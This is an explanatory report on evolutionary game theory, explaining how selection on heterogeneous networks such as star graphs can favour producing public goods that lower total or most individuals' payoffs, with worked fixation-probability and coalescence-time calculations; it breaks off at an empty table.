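# Why natural selection can favour prosocial behaviour that leaves a population worse off

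## What do "favoured by selection" and "worse off" mean here?

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematical biology and economics that deals with populations in which an individual's success depends on what the others do. One of its oldest problems is prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that reduce the actor's own success and benefit somebody else. Most research on it concerns how such behaviour can survive, given that those who take the benefits without helping others tend to do better. A smaller body of work covers how the population fares once the behaviour has spread. Under some conditions, selection favours prosocial behaviour even though all or most members of the population end up with less than they would have had if nobody had behaved prosocially.

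In a star network of 500 individuals, one individual, the hub, is linked to all the others, and the 499 others, the leaves, are linked only to the hub. Suppose everyone gives up 1 to produce a good worth 1/10 in total, which is divided equally among the producer's neighbours. The hub receives 1/10 from each of the 499 leaves and comes out 48.9 ahead. Each leaf receives only about 0.0002 from the hub and comes out almost exactly 1 behind. The population as a whole is 450 worse off than if nobody had produced anything. Yet McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, calculated that if members copy their neighbours, with some preference for the better-off ones, this population can spend about 64% of its time with everybody producing.

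In the model, "selection", "favoured" and "worse off" each mean something slightly different from their everyday sense, and the explanation of how selection could leave a population worse off depends a good deal on those meanings.

### The donation game in a well-mixed population

The simplest model of prosocial behaviour is the donation game. Two individuals meet, and each is either a producer or a non-producer. A producer loses c and gives the other individual a benefit b. A non-producer loses nothing and gives nothing. An individual's payoff is what it gains minus what it loses, so two producers get b − c each and two non-producers get 0. When a producer meets a non-producer, the producer gets −c and the non-producer gets b. Producing lowers an individual's own payoff by c, whatever the other individual does.

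Now put N individuals in a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone else equally often, and suppose that i of them are producers. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the average payoffs per encounter:

- producer: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- non-producer: bi/(N − 1)

The term is i − 1 because a producer does not receive its own good, so it can meet one fewer producer than a non-producer can. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that the producer's disadvantage is c + b/(N − 1), however many producers there are. With N = 100, b = 3, c = 1 and half the population producing, a producer has an average payoff of 0.48 and a non-producer 1.52.

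Selection therefore replaces producers with non-producers. Each individual who switches moves to the type that is doing better at that moment, but the average payoff, (b − c)i/N, falls with each switch. In the example, it falls from 2 when everyone produces to 1 at the halfway point and 0 when no one does.

This does not contradict Fisher's fundamental theorem, the result that average fitness increases under constant selection. Nowak, who measures b and c directly in fitness, points out that the theorem does not apply here because an individual's fitness depends on how common producers are. So there is no general reason to expect selection to maximise the common good. In the well-mixed population, selection removes a behaviour that would have benefited everyone, while on the star it spreads one that harms nearly everyone.

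### Three types of good on a network

Real populations are not well mixed. In a network model, each individual has a fixed position and interacts only with the neighbours it is linked to. This can help producers, who may form clusters and benefit one another. A network is regular if all individuals have the same number of neighbours, as on a square grid, and heterogeneous otherwise. The star is about as heterogeneous as a network can be.

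When a producer has several neighbours, "pays c so that another gets b" leaves open whether one neighbour's share of the good reduces another's, and whether the cost grows with the number of recipients. McAvoy and colleagues therefore classify goods with two letters, one for the benefit and one for the cost. Each letter is p if the quantity is proportional to the number of neighbours and f if it is fixed.

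| Type | A producer with k neighbours pays | Each neighbour receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp-good | kc | b | a blood donor who gives each person in need as much as possible |
| ff-good | c | b/k | a blood donor who gives one fixed amount, to be divided among those in need |
| pf-good | c | b | looking after a public park, writing open-source software |

Blood appears twice because the type depends on how the donor gives as well as on what is given. Within reason, one visitor's enjoyment of a park takes nothing from the next visitor's, and upkeep costs the same however many people visit. The fourth combination, the fp-good, has a fixed total benefit and a cost for each recipient, as when a donor has something to hand out and the cost comes from delivering it.

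An individual's payoff is the total benefit it receives from neighbours who produce, minus its own cost if it produces. For an ff-good, the payoff also depends on how many links those neighbours have. A producer with one link gives its neighbour b, while a producer with 499 links gives each neighbour b/499.

On a regular network, the distinctions between the three types of good hardly matter. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours and everyone produces, each individual gets 4(b − c) from a pp-good, b − c from an ff-good and 4b − c from a pf-good. Results for ff-goods on the grid therefore also apply to pf-goods if b is multiplied by four, and to pp-goods if both b and c are multiplied by four.

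No such conversion exists on a heterogeneous network, as a line of three individuals shows. The middle individual has two neighbours and each end individual has one. Suppose b = 3, c = 2 and everyone produces.

| Type | Payoff in the middle | Payoff at each end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp-good | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| ff-good | 4 | −1/2 | 3 |
| pf-good | 4 | 1 | 6 |

With the ff-good, the middle individual receives two undivided gifts of 3 and gives out two halves of 1.5 each. No single change to b and c for everyone turns one row of the table into another. In some network models, though, the type of good does not change the conclusions. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) analysed both pf- and ff-goods and reported qualitatively the same results.

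### Who copies whom

Selection acts through an update rule, which determines who copies whom and how payoffs affect that choice. Each of the three rules here turns an individual's payoff u into a weight, exp(δu), where δ is the strength of selection. When δ is 0, all weights equal 1 and payoffs have no effect.

*Pairwise comparison (PC).* A random individual looks at one random neighbour. It copies the neighbour's type with a probability equal to the neighbour's weight divided by the sum of their two weights, and otherwise keeps its own type. If their payoffs are equal, the probability is 0.5. With δ = 0.01, it is 0.5025 if the neighbour's payoff is higher by 1, and about 0.62 if it is higher by 50.

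Under *death-birth (DB)* updating, a random individual dies or leaves, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, each succeeding with a probability proportional to its weight. The old occupant's payoff and type play no part. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied this rule for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. McAvoy and colleagues suggest interpreting it as staff turnover, where a newcomer picks up the habits of someone nearby.

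*Imitation (IM).* A random individual either keeps its own type or takes a neighbour's, choosing among itself and all its neighbours with probability proportional to weight.

The rules differ in how much information the individual uses and in whether it must copy a neighbour. Suppose a non-producer with a payoff of 0 has two neighbours, a producer with a payoff of 3 and a non-producer with a payoff of 1, and let δ = 0.1. When it updates, it becomes a producer with probability 0.29 under PC, 0.55 under DB and 0.39 under IM. Without selection, these probabilities would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.33. If the individual instead had to copy one randomly chosen neighbour, payoffs would have no effect.

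Under all three rules, adding the same amount to everybody's payoff, or subtracting it, leaves every probability unchanged, because the weights all change by a common factor, which cancels. Only payoff differences between individuals close to one another on the network matter, so a population in which everybody has lost 1,000 evolves just like one in which everybody has gained 1,000. A payoff affects only an individual's chance of being copied; it is not a number of offspring. The population size is fixed, so a population with a total payoff of −450 does not shrink or die out in this model, though a real one might.

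### What "favoured" means

Without mutation, a type that has vanished cannot return, so copying eventually leaves only producers or only non-producers, and which one remains is partly luck. The fixation probability of a type is the chance that it takes over the whole population when it starts as a single mutant among individuals of the other type. ρ_A is the fixation probability of a producer among non-producers, and ρ_B is that of a non-producer among producers, each averaged over all the positions where the mutant might first appear.

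When payoffs have no influence, both probabilities are 1/N. Everyone's type will eventually trace back to exactly one of the N original individuals, so their chances of being that individual add up to 1 and average 1/N. When payoffs do have an influence, the two probabilities differ, and McAvoy and colleagues say that selection favours producers if ρ_A > ρ_B.

That is a relative test, which compares the two types with each other. An absolute test compares one type with pure chance, by checking whether ρ_A > 1/N. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses both. The tests can disagree in some games, because both types may do better than chance as rare mutants, so the type that loses the relative test still passes the absolute one. The rest of this report uses the relative test because it shows where the population spends its time.

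The link to time runs through rare mutation. Suppose that now and then, with a small probability, a single mutant appears in a population that is otherwise all of one type. Usually the mutant's type dies out again, and occasionally it takes over. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that as mutation becomes rarer, such a population spends almost all its time in the uniform states, and that their shares depend on how often each type of mutant appears and how likely it is to take over. If both types of mutant appear equally often, the population leaves the all-non-producer state at a rate proportional to ρ_A and leaves the all-producer state at a rate proportional to ρ_B. Over a long period it must make the two journeys equally often, so

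share of time with everyone producing = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

This is more than one half exactly when ρ_A > ρ_B. "Favoured" therefore means more than half the time, and possibly only slightly more. For the good worth 1/10, the highest figure McAvoy and colleagues found on the star as they varied the strength of selection was 64%, so even then the population consists entirely of non-producers for more than a third of the time. It keeps switching between the two states, and a producer mutant is about 1.8 times as likely to take over a population of non-producers as a non-producer mutant is to take over a population of producers.

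The formula changes if one type of mutant is more common than the other. Fudenberg and Imhof stress that the ratio of the mutation rates matters, however small the rates are. If producers on the star turned into non-producers twice as often as the reverse, the 64% would fall to about 47%, even though every fixation probability would stay the same. Selection would still favour producers, because ρ_A > ρ_B would still hold, but the population would spend less than half its time producing.

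The well-mixed population gives a clean case to compare. Nguyen and colleagues derive the ratio of the two fixation probabilities there exactly, for a rule of the PC kind, and with no outside rewards or punishments it comes to

ρ_A / ρ_B = exp(−δ[(N − 1)c + b]).

The exponent is negative for any positive b and c, so selection never favours producers. A larger benefit slightly increases their disadvantage, because a producer is the only individual that gets nothing from its own good. With the earlier numbers (N = 100, b = 3, c = 1) and δ = 0.01, the ratio is 0.36 and the population produces a little over a quarter of the time. At δ = 0.1, it produces less than 1/25,000 of the time.

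No formula this simple is known for an arbitrary heterogeneous network, and exact calculation at a given strength of selection quickly becomes infeasible. The star is an exception because of its symmetry. Most results therefore concern weak selection, where payoffs only slightly change the chances of being copied. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) restates the definition for this case, by which producers are favoured if raising δ from 0 to a small positive value raises ρ_A − ρ_B. That difference is zero at δ = 0, so the condition is that ρ_A exceeds ρ_B when δ is small and positive. For a given network and type of good, whether producers are favoured depends on how b/c compares with a single number, the critical ratio.

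A weak-selection result shows which behaviour selection favours, but not how strongly. When selection is very weak and "favours" producers, a population might spend only 50.1% of its time with everyone producing. The weak-selection results alone therefore give some support to the objection that harm favoured so slightly is hardly worth worrying about. The 64% matters because it comes from a calculation at stronger selection, where the tilt towards producers is no longer negligible.

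### Three standards for a good outcome

Whether the all-producer state is good for the population is a separate question. At the end of their paper, McAvoy and colleagues suggest three possible standards for judging this: that production increases total wealth, that it makes everyone better off, and that it distributes wealth evenly. The comparison is always with the state where nobody produces and every payoff is 0, so an individual with a negative payoff when everyone produces would be better off if nobody did.

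For total payoff, it is enough to count the benefits and costs created, wherever they land.

- With a pp-good, each producer creates b and pays c for every neighbour it has. Every gift adds b − c to the total, so the total is positive exactly when b > c.
- With an ff-good, each producer creates b and pays c once. The total is N(b − c), and again the condition is b > c.
- With a pf-good, each producer pays c once but creates b for every neighbour. If individuals have d neighbours on average, the total is N(db − c), which is positive exactly when b/c > 1/d.

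The shape of the network does not affect the first two conditions, and it affects the third only through the average number of neighbours. On a star of 500, that average is 1.996, so a pf-good raises total payoff as long as b is slightly more than half of c. A good that meets its condition is wealth-producing, and one that lowers total payoff is wealth-reducing. The ff-good in the opening example, with b = 1/10 and c = 1, is wealth-reducing on any network.

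Adding up payoffs in this way treats a unit gained by the hub as making up for a unit lost by a leaf. Anyone who rejects that trade-off will prefer the second standard, under which no individual's payoff may fall below zero. McAvoy and colleagues call a breach of this standard "harmful prosociality". With pp- and pf-goods, it can happen only if b < c. In a pp-good, each individual receives b and bears a cost of c for every neighbour. In a pf-good, each individual receives b from at least one neighbour and bears the cost c only once. With ff-goods, a breach can happen even when b > c. In the line of three individuals, the ff-good has b = 3 and c = 2 and a total payoff of 3, but the two individuals at the ends, who make up two thirds of the population, each lose half a unit.

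The third standard, equal payoffs, is even harder to meet on a heterogeneous network. Even the pp-good on the line, which leaves everyone better off, gives the middle individual twice what each end gets, because the middle has twice as many neighbours. Payoffs can also be equal but poor, as when nobody produces and everyone gets 0. "Worse off" can therefore refer to the population's total payoff or to the payoffs of particular individuals, and a good can raise the total while most individuals lose.

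## How is it worked out whether producers are favoured on a given network?

A network of 100 individuals has 2^100 possible states, too many to work through to find the two fixation probabilities. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* that, for selection of arbitrary strength, no fast general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

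Weak selection makes the problem manageable because the population drifts almost as it would without payoffs, so it is enough to add up the small effects of selection along the way. In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues used this to show that selection favours producers on large regular networks under DB if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. Their method was an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. A decade later, Allen and colleagues found the first exact condition for any network.

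In Allen and colleagues' main model, each individual received the average of what it earned from its neighbours, whereas the networks in the previous section add the earnings up. With averaging, everyone gets b − c when everyone produces, whatever the network looks like. Allen and colleagues also proved that the critical ratio, when positive, is always above 1. So wherever selection favoured producers in that model, b exceeded c and everyone ended up better off. McAvoy and colleagues kept the mathematical method but let benefits and costs depend on who gives and who receives.

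### A producer against its neighbours

Under PC, individual i looks at a neighbour j and copies it with a probability that, for small δ, is close to

1/2 + δ(u_j − u_i)/4,

where u_i and u_j are their payoffs. The 1/2 is drift, and the rest is selection. To see the effect of selection alone, one needs a way of counting producers in which drift by itself creates no trend.

The expected number of producers in a plain head count can change even when payoffs play no part. Take a star network with ten leaves, where one leaf is the only producer. In a given update, the hub copies that leaf with probability 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/220, while the leaf copies the hub with probability 1/11 × 1/2 = 1/22. The lone producer is therefore ten times as likely to disappear as to be joined by a second. Counting the hub as 1/2 and each leaf as 1/20 corrects this, because the expected gain, 1/220 × 1/2, and the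 expected loss, 1/22 × 1/20, are then both 1/440.

These weights are the positions' reproductive values, written π_i. Under PC and DB, a position's reproductive value is its number of neighbours divided by the sum of those numbers over all positions. It is also the chance that a mutant in that position takes over when payoffs have no influence, which is 1/2 for the hub of this star and 1/20 for each leaf. The average over the eleven positions is 1/11, which is the 1/N of the neutral case. Under IM an individual may keep its own type, so it counts as one of its own neighbours. The hub's value is then 11/31 and each leaf's is 2/31.

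With this weighting, drift cancels out in every state. What remains, to first order in δ, is an expected change per update in the weighted share of producers of

(δ/2N) × Σ π_i (u_i − average payoff of i's neighbours),

where the sum runs over the producers. Selection pushes the share up whenever producers, weighted in this way, earn more than their neighbours do. Averaging over the states that a drifting population passes through gives the condition of McAvoy and colleagues for PC: selection favours producers if a producer, picked with probability π_i, on average earns more than a randomly chosen neighbour of it.

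In symbols, let C_i be the total cost that i pays if it produces, and B_li the benefit that l gives to i if l produces. Let p_ij be the chance that a random neighbour of i is j, and s_ij the chance that i and j have the same type at a time when both types are present. The condition is

Σ_i π_i (−C_i + Σ_l s_il B_li) > Σ_i π_i Σ_j p_ij (−s_ij C_j + Σ_l s_il B_lj).

The left side is the expected payoff of a producer at i, which always pays the cost and receives something from each l that is also a producer. The right side is the expected payoff of a neighbour j, which pays the cost only if it is also a producer.

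Under death-birth updating (DB), neighbours compete for a vacant place, so a producer's rivals are its neighbours' other neighbours. The producer is therefore compared with an individual reached from it in two random steps, possibly the producer itself. Imitation updating (IM) also uses two random steps, but on a network where everyone is also their own neighbour.

The same inequality underlies all three cases and applies to almost any update rule. It compares the chance that a producer replaces a random individual with the chance that a random individual replaces a producer. Payoffs enter the inequality only as expected values. McAvoy and colleagues show that, as a result, the critical ratio under weak selection is the same whether an individual gives a whole good to one randomly chosen neighbour or divides it among all neighbours.

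### How often two positions share a type

The remaining unknowns, the probabilities s_ij, can be found by tracing each individual's type backwards in time. Individual i got its type from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. This chain of sources is a random walk on the network. If the walks from i and j meet, both individuals got their type from the same source, so their types are the same. The longer the walks take to meet, the more likely it is that one leads back to the mutant and the other does not.

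The expected time until they meet is the coalescence time, τ_ij. It is 0 if i and j are the same position, and otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_m p_im τ_mj + ½ Σ_m p_jm τ_im.

At each time step, a coin toss decides which of the two walkers moves to a random neighbour, and the expected time from there is the τ of the new pair. Allen and colleagues show that, under DB, τ_ij is also the expected number of updates during which i and j have different types, if a single mutant appears at a random position and payoffs have no influence. PC gives the same τ, because although an individual keeps its own type in half of the neutral updates, this slows all pairs equally. For IM, τ is calculated with everyone counted as their own neighbour.

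The probability of differing, 1 − s_ij, is the coalescence time τ_ij times a constant that is the same for every pair, so the constant cancels from the condition. Finding the coalescence times for a population of 100 requires solving 4,950 linear equations. With the obvious method, the number of operations grows as N^6, where N is the population size, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. McAvoy's 2026 paper on meeting times reduces the growth to nearly N^3. Coalescence times are now a common tool. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* applies them to games that change over time, where the meeting times of three walkers matter as well as those of two.

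The condition is simpler than it first appears because a position picked with probability proportional to its reproductive value has the same probability distribution as the position reached from it by one random step. On the star, for example, each is the hub half the time. If everybody produced, the producer and its neighbour would therefore earn the same on average, however unequal the network, so a well-connected position does not in itself favour producers. The condition depends on how far each of the two falls short of that common average because some individuals do not produce. Both miss some benefits, and the neighbour also avoids the cost of producing whenever it is a non-producer.

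Write B_lj as bβ_lj and C_j as cγ_j, so that β and γ describe how a good spreads its benefits and costs, whatever its size. The condition for PC is then

b × Σ_ij π_i p_ij Σ_l (τ_il − τ_jl) β_lj > c × Σ_ij π_i p_ij τ_ij γ_j.

The sum next to b measures how much more benefit the neighbour misses than the producer does. The sum next to c measures how much cost the neighbour saves. If the first sum is positive, the critical ratio is

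(b/c)* = [Σ_ij π_i p_ij τ_ij γ_j] / [Σ_ij π_i p_ij Σ_l (τ_il − τ_jl) β_lj].

For death-birth (DB) updating, one replaces p_ij outside the sum over l with the probability of moving from i to j in two steps. When the lower sum is negative, no good with positive b and c satisfies the condition, and selection can instead favour giving up some of one's own payoff to harm others.

### The star in full

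Take a star with n leaves. It has only two coalescence times to find: x between the hub and a leaf, and y between two different leaves. Two walkers on different leaves cannot meet in one step, because whichever one moves must go to the hub. So y = 1 + x. If one walker is at the hub and the other on a leaf, then half the time the leaf walker moves to the hub and they meet. Otherwise the hub walker moves to a random leaf, which is a different leaf from the other walker's with probability (n − 1)/n. So

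x = 1 + ½ × ((n − 1)/n) × y.

The solution is x = (3n − 1)/(n + 1) and y = 4n/(n + 1). With ten leaves, x is about 2.64 and y about 3.64. Two leaves are less likely to share a type than the hub and a leaf are, because leaves can copy one another only through the hub.

For an ff-good, the comparison is between the average benefits that a producer and its neighbour miss, leaving out the common constant. Half the time the producer is the hub. It misses nxb from the non-producing leaves, while its neighbour, a leaf, misses nothing because its only giver is the hub. The other half of the time the producer is a leaf. It receives b/n if the hub produces, so it misses xb/n. Its neighbour, the hub, misses (n − 1)yb from the other leaves.

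With ten leaves, the producer misses out on ½(26.36 + 0.26)b = 13.31b in benefits and its neighbour on ½ × 32.73b = 16.36b, so the producer is 3.05b better off. The neighbour avoids the cost of producing whenever it is a non-producer, which is worth xc = 2.64c. Selection therefore favours producers if 3.05b > 2.64c, or b/c > 0.86.

The calculation changes only slightly for the other two goods. With pp- and pf-goods, a leaf receives the whole of b from the hub, so a producing leaf misses out on ten times as much when the hub does not produce. With pp-goods, the costs also change, because a hub that does not produce saves 10c.

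| Good | Producer's advantage in benefits (10 leaves) | Neighbour's saving in costs (10 leaves) | Critical ratio (10 leaves) | Critical ratio (n leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ff | 3.05b | 2.64c | 0.86 | 2n(3n − 1) / ((n + 1)(n² − 4n + 1)) |
| pp | 1.86b | 14.5c | 7.8 | (3n − 1)(n + 1) / (n² − 6n + 1) |
| pf | 1.86b | 2.64c | 1.4 | 2(3n − 1) / (n² − 6n + 1) |

The ratios change quickly with the size of the star.

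| Leaves | ff | pp | pf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | never favoured | never favoured | never favoured |
| 4 | 17.6 | never favoured | never favoured |
| 6 | 2.2 | 119 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 3.2 | 0.064 |
| 499 | 0.012 | 3.0 | 0.012 |

The smallest star on which the critical ratio for an ff-good is below 1 has ten leaves. A critical ratio below 1 means that selection can favour producers of a good whose cost exceeds its benefit. The good in the opening example has b/c = 0.1 on a star with 499 leaves, which is about eight times the critical ratio. For pp-goods, the critical ratio falls towards 3 as the star grows but never goes below it.

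On the star, whether selection can favour producers depends on the update rule. Under DB it never does, however large b is. Two steps from the hub lead back to the hub, so the hub competes only with itself. Two steps from a leaf lead to a leaf, and since all leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, a producing leaf is behind by its cost. Allen and colleagues found the same obstacle in their model with averaged payoffs, but also found that joining the hubs of two large stars removes it and gives a critical ratio of 5/2. Under IM, a leaf does compete with the hub, and the star again supports producers. For an ff-good, the IM condition gives a critical ratio of 2.1 with ten leaves and below 1 with 19 or more.

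### Regular networks

On a regular network where everyone has d neighbours, the condition reduces to three numbers. Let t_1, t_2 and t_3 be the average coalescence times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. With an ff-good, a producer receives from individuals one step away, so the benefit it misses is proportional to t_1. Its neighbour receives from individuals two steps away from the producer, and an individual two steps away receives from individuals three steps away. Their losses are proportional to t_2 and t_3. The costs they save are proportional to t_1 for the neighbour and t_2 for the individual two steps away. So selection favours producers

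- under PC if b(t_2 − t_1) > ct_1
- under DB if b(t_3 − t_1) > ct_2.

Allen and colleagues show that on a regular network, two walkers that start together take N units of time on average to meet again, from which it follows that

t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2, t_3 = N − 3 + N/d.

Under PC, the condition is therefore −b > c(N − 1), or equivalently (N − 1)c + b < 0, which is impossible when b and c are positive. The quantity (N − 1)c + b also appears in the exponent of the exact formula for the well-mixed population, so under PC and weak selection, a grid or a ring is no better for producers than no structure. This is because a producer's neighbour always has at least that producer beside it, while the producer cannot receive its own good. On a regular network, the clustering of producers is not enough to make up for this.

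DB does better. The condition becomes b(N/d − 2) > c(N − 2), so the critical ratio for pp- and ff-goods is

(b/c)* = d(N − 2)/(N − 2d).

For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, the ratio is 4.26. As the population size N grows, the ratio approaches the number of neighbours d, which matches the rule Ohtsuki and colleagues had found. If everyone has at least half the population as neighbours, selection never favours producers. The ratio for pf-goods is smaller by a factor of d, so in the same population it is 1.07.

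All these ratios are above 1, so on a regular network selection under DB favours only goods that leave everyone better off, and not all of those. When each individual has four neighbours, a pf-good raises everybody's payoff if b/c is above 1/4, but selection favours it only if b/c is above 1.07.

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) extended these results to any starting arrangement of producers and non-producers in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*. They found that weak selection never favours producers under birth-death updating, where individuals first compete to spread their type and the winner then replaces a neighbour. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) covered networks with links of different strengths in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*. If everyone's links have the same total strength, the network's effect depends only on an effective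 number of neighbours.

Two networks with nearly the same critical ratio can still differ a good deal in how strongly selection favours producers. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) makes the general point that critical ratios alone are not enough for comparing networks, and regular networks show why. To first order, the fixation probability of a producer under DB is

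ρ_A = (1/N) × [1 + (δ/2)(b(t_3 − t_1) − ct_2)].

When d = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the critical ratio for a population of 100 is 4.26, and producers are 0.85% more likely to take over than they would be by chance. With 1,000 individuals, the ratio is only slightly lower, at 4.02, but the advantage over chance is 12%. If mutation is rare, everyone is a producer about 50.4% of the time in the smaller population and about 56% of the time in the larger one.

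The predicted threshold assumes weak selection, but in Allen and colleagues' simulations on several types of heterogeneous network with 100 individuals, it was still accurate when producing reduced an individual's reproductive rate by 2.5%.

### What costs can and cannot change

In the formula for the critical ratio, costs appear only in the upper sum. Its terms are all zero or positive, since coalescence times and costs are never negative. The sign of the ratio therefore depends on the lower sum, which contains only benefits. Costs can change the ratio's size, but they don't affect whether selection could favour producers at some value of b/c.

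It follows that a network that can support producers of pp-goods can also support producers of pf-goods, and vice versa, because the two goods distribute benefits in the same way. Both have 1.86b in the table for ten leaves. The ff-good pairs in the same way with the fp-good, which has a critical ratio of 14.5/3.05, or about 4.8, on that star. On some networks, such as stars with four or five leaves, only producers of ff- and fp-goods can spread. Of the networks that McAvoy and colleagues examined, more could support producers of ff-goods than producers of pp- or pf-goods.

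### Why pp-goods need b greater than c

For pp-goods, every star that had a critical ratio had one above 1. The same holds for every network under PC, DB and IM, and McAvoy and colleagues give an argument for this that does not need coalescence times.

Suppose b ≤ c. A producer with k neighbours loses kc and receives at most kb, so its payoff is at most k(b − c), which is zero or less. A non-producer loses nothing, so its payoff is never below zero. Every non-producer therefore does at least as well as every producer in every state.

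Under PC, this means that a producer comparing itself with a non-producer switches with probability at least 1/2, and a non-producer comparing itself with a producer switches with probability at most 1/2. Under DB and IM, each producer competing for a place has no more weight than each non-producer competing for it, so the chance that a producer fills the place is no higher than under drift. Drift leaves the expected weighted share of producers unchanged in every state, so selection can only lower that expected share or leave it the same.

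A single producer in a random position has an average reproductive value of 1/N, so the producers' share of the population, weighted by reproductive value, starts at 1/N on average. This share ends at either 1 or 0, and its expected value cannot rise, so the chance that it ends at 1 is at most 1/N, which gives ρ_A ≤ 1/N. If the population starts with a single non-producer, the producers' share starts at 1 − 1/N on average, and the same reasoning gives ρ_B ≥ 1/N. Selection therefore does not favour producers. This argument does not require selection to be weak.

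So selection can favour producers of a pp-good only if b > c. When everyone produces, an individual with k neighbours then gets k(b − c), which is positive, so under these three rules a pp-good that selection favours makes every individual better off. An fp-good also needs b > c to be favoured, because its producers too lose c for every neighbour and receive at most b from each.

With ff- and pf-goods, the first step fails, because a producer bears the cost c only once, however many neighbours give to it. On a star with 499 leaves, with b = 1/10 and c = 1, if the hub and 30 of the leaves produce, the hub receives 3 and bears a cost of 1, for a payoff of 2. Each leaf that does not produce gets 0.0002 with an ff-good and 0.1 with a pf-good. The hub therefore has a higher payoff than every non-producer, although the good costs at least ten times what any one recipient gets from it.

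A single state of this kind only removes the obstacle to producers. In the same state, the 30 producing leaves each have a payoff of −0.9 or lower, which counts against them whenever the hub compares itself with one of them. Finding out which effect is greater requires averaging over all the states that the population drifts through, which gives the 0.012 in the table for this star.

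## How can a good that costs more than it yields still spread?

On a star of one hub and ten leaves under pairwise comparison (PC), weak selection favours producers of an ff-good with b = 0.9 and c = 1, because b/c = 0.9 exceeds the critical ratio of about 0.86. Yet each producer lowers the population's total payoff by 0.1. When everyone produces, the hub receives 0.9 from each leaf and earns 8 after subtracting its cost of 1. Each leaf receives a tenth of the hub's 0.9 and earns −0.91 after the same cost. The total is 8 − 9.1 = −1.1.

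### From one leaf to the whole star

Suppose a single producer appears in a population where nobody produces and every payoff is 0. Ten times out of eleven it appears in a leaf. Producing lowers its payoff to −1, since its only neighbour, the hub, does not produce and so gives nothing back. The hub receives the whole benefit of 0.9.

At this point selection works only weakly against the producer. When δ = 0.1, a hub that looks at the producing leaf copies it with probability 0.45, compared with 0.5 under pure drift. The more serious obstacle is that the leaf looks at the hub ten times as often as the hub looks at that leaf, so most producers disappear before spreading at all.

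Occasionally the hub copies the producing leaf. It then receives 0.9 from that leaf and loses 1 by producing, for a total of −0.1, while each of the nine non-producing leaves gets 0.09. The gap is only 0.19, so a leaf that compares itself with the hub is almost as likely to copy it as not. If one of the nine does become a producer, the hub has two producing leaves and earns 0.8, more than anyone else.

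In general, a producing hub with k producing leaves earns kb − c, and a non-producing leaf earns b/(N − 1). As McAvoy and colleagues point out, the hub therefore out-earns everybody once

k > c/b + 1/(N − 1).

Here the right side is 1.21, so two leaves are enough. From then on selection helps producers spread, and each leaf that copies the hub adds another 0.9 to the hub's payoff, which makes the remaining leaves more likely to copy it. On a star of 500 with b = 1/10 and c = 1, drift only has to carry producers to the threshold of 11 leaves out of 499.

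The losses of the producing leaves don't stop this process, because a leaf can copy only the hub. Once the hub produces, a producing leaf has only a producer to copy, so it stays a producer however little it earns. Non-producing leaves always earn 1 more than producing leaves, but leaves never compare themselves with each other. In any one update, the chance that somebody looks at the hub is 10/11, while the chance that somebody looks at a given leaf is 1/110. Production can spread because its benefits collect at the hub, which nearly everyone copies, while most of its costs fall on the leaves.

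Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, describe the same feedback for the ordinary case in which b exceeds c. A cooperator in a favourable position raises its own payoff by surrounding itself with cooperators, while a defector there lowers its payoff by surrounding itself with defectors. On a star, this feedback can work even when b does not exceed c, as long as the hub collects enough separate gifts to make up for its single cost.

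### The way back

Now suppose that everyone produces except one leaf. That leaf earns 0.09, which is 1 more than the other leaves earn, but none of them can copy it. The hub has lost one of its ten contributors and still earns (N − 2)b − c = 7.1. When δ = 0.1, the hub copies the non-producing leaf with probability 0.33 if it looks at that leaf, and the leaf goes back to producing with probability 0.67 if it looks at the hub.

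A non-producer that reaches the hub spreads easily. It avoids the cost of 1 and still receives 0.9 from each of the nine producing leaves, so it earns 8.1, while each producing leaf earns −1. Its advantage shrinks by 0.9 with each leaf that copies it, because that leaf stops producing.

When δ = 0.1, each mutant's exact chance of taking over the star of eleven individuals is as follows.

| Mutant | Chance of taking over | Chance without selection |
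|---|---|---|
| Producer in a leaf | 4.6% | 5% |
| Non-producer in a leaf | 3.2% | 5% |
| Producer at the hub | 54% | 50% |
| Non-producer at the hub | 66% | 50% |

Selection works against both types when they start in a leaf, but much more strongly against the non-producer. Non-producers have the higher fixation probability when mutants start at the hub, but ten mutants in eleven start in a leaf. The average fixation probabilities are therefore ρ_A = 9.16% for producers and ρ_B = 8.88% for non-producers, on either side of the neutral 9.09%. Maciejewski and his coauthors point out that on heterogeneous networks, where mutants tend to appear affects their chances, so a comparison of fixation probabilities has to allow for this.

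The advantage in this example is small. With rare mutation, the population would spend about 50.8% of its time with everyone producing. The example illustrates the mechanism but not how strong it can be, because the population has only eleven individuals and b/c is just above the critical ratio. The effect is stronger in larger stars, such as the one with 500 individuals and a figure of 64%.

### Why the two journeys do not cancel out

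Holding the hub helps both types, but not equally. The difference appears when each mixed state of the population is paired with its mirror image, in which producers and non-producers are swapped. Drift produces the two states equally often, and the hub has the same number of leaves of its own type in both. However, its payoff advantage over the leaves of the other type differs between the two states.

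| Leaves of the hub's type | Lead of a producing hub over a non-producing leaf | Lead of a non-producing hub over a producing leaf | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
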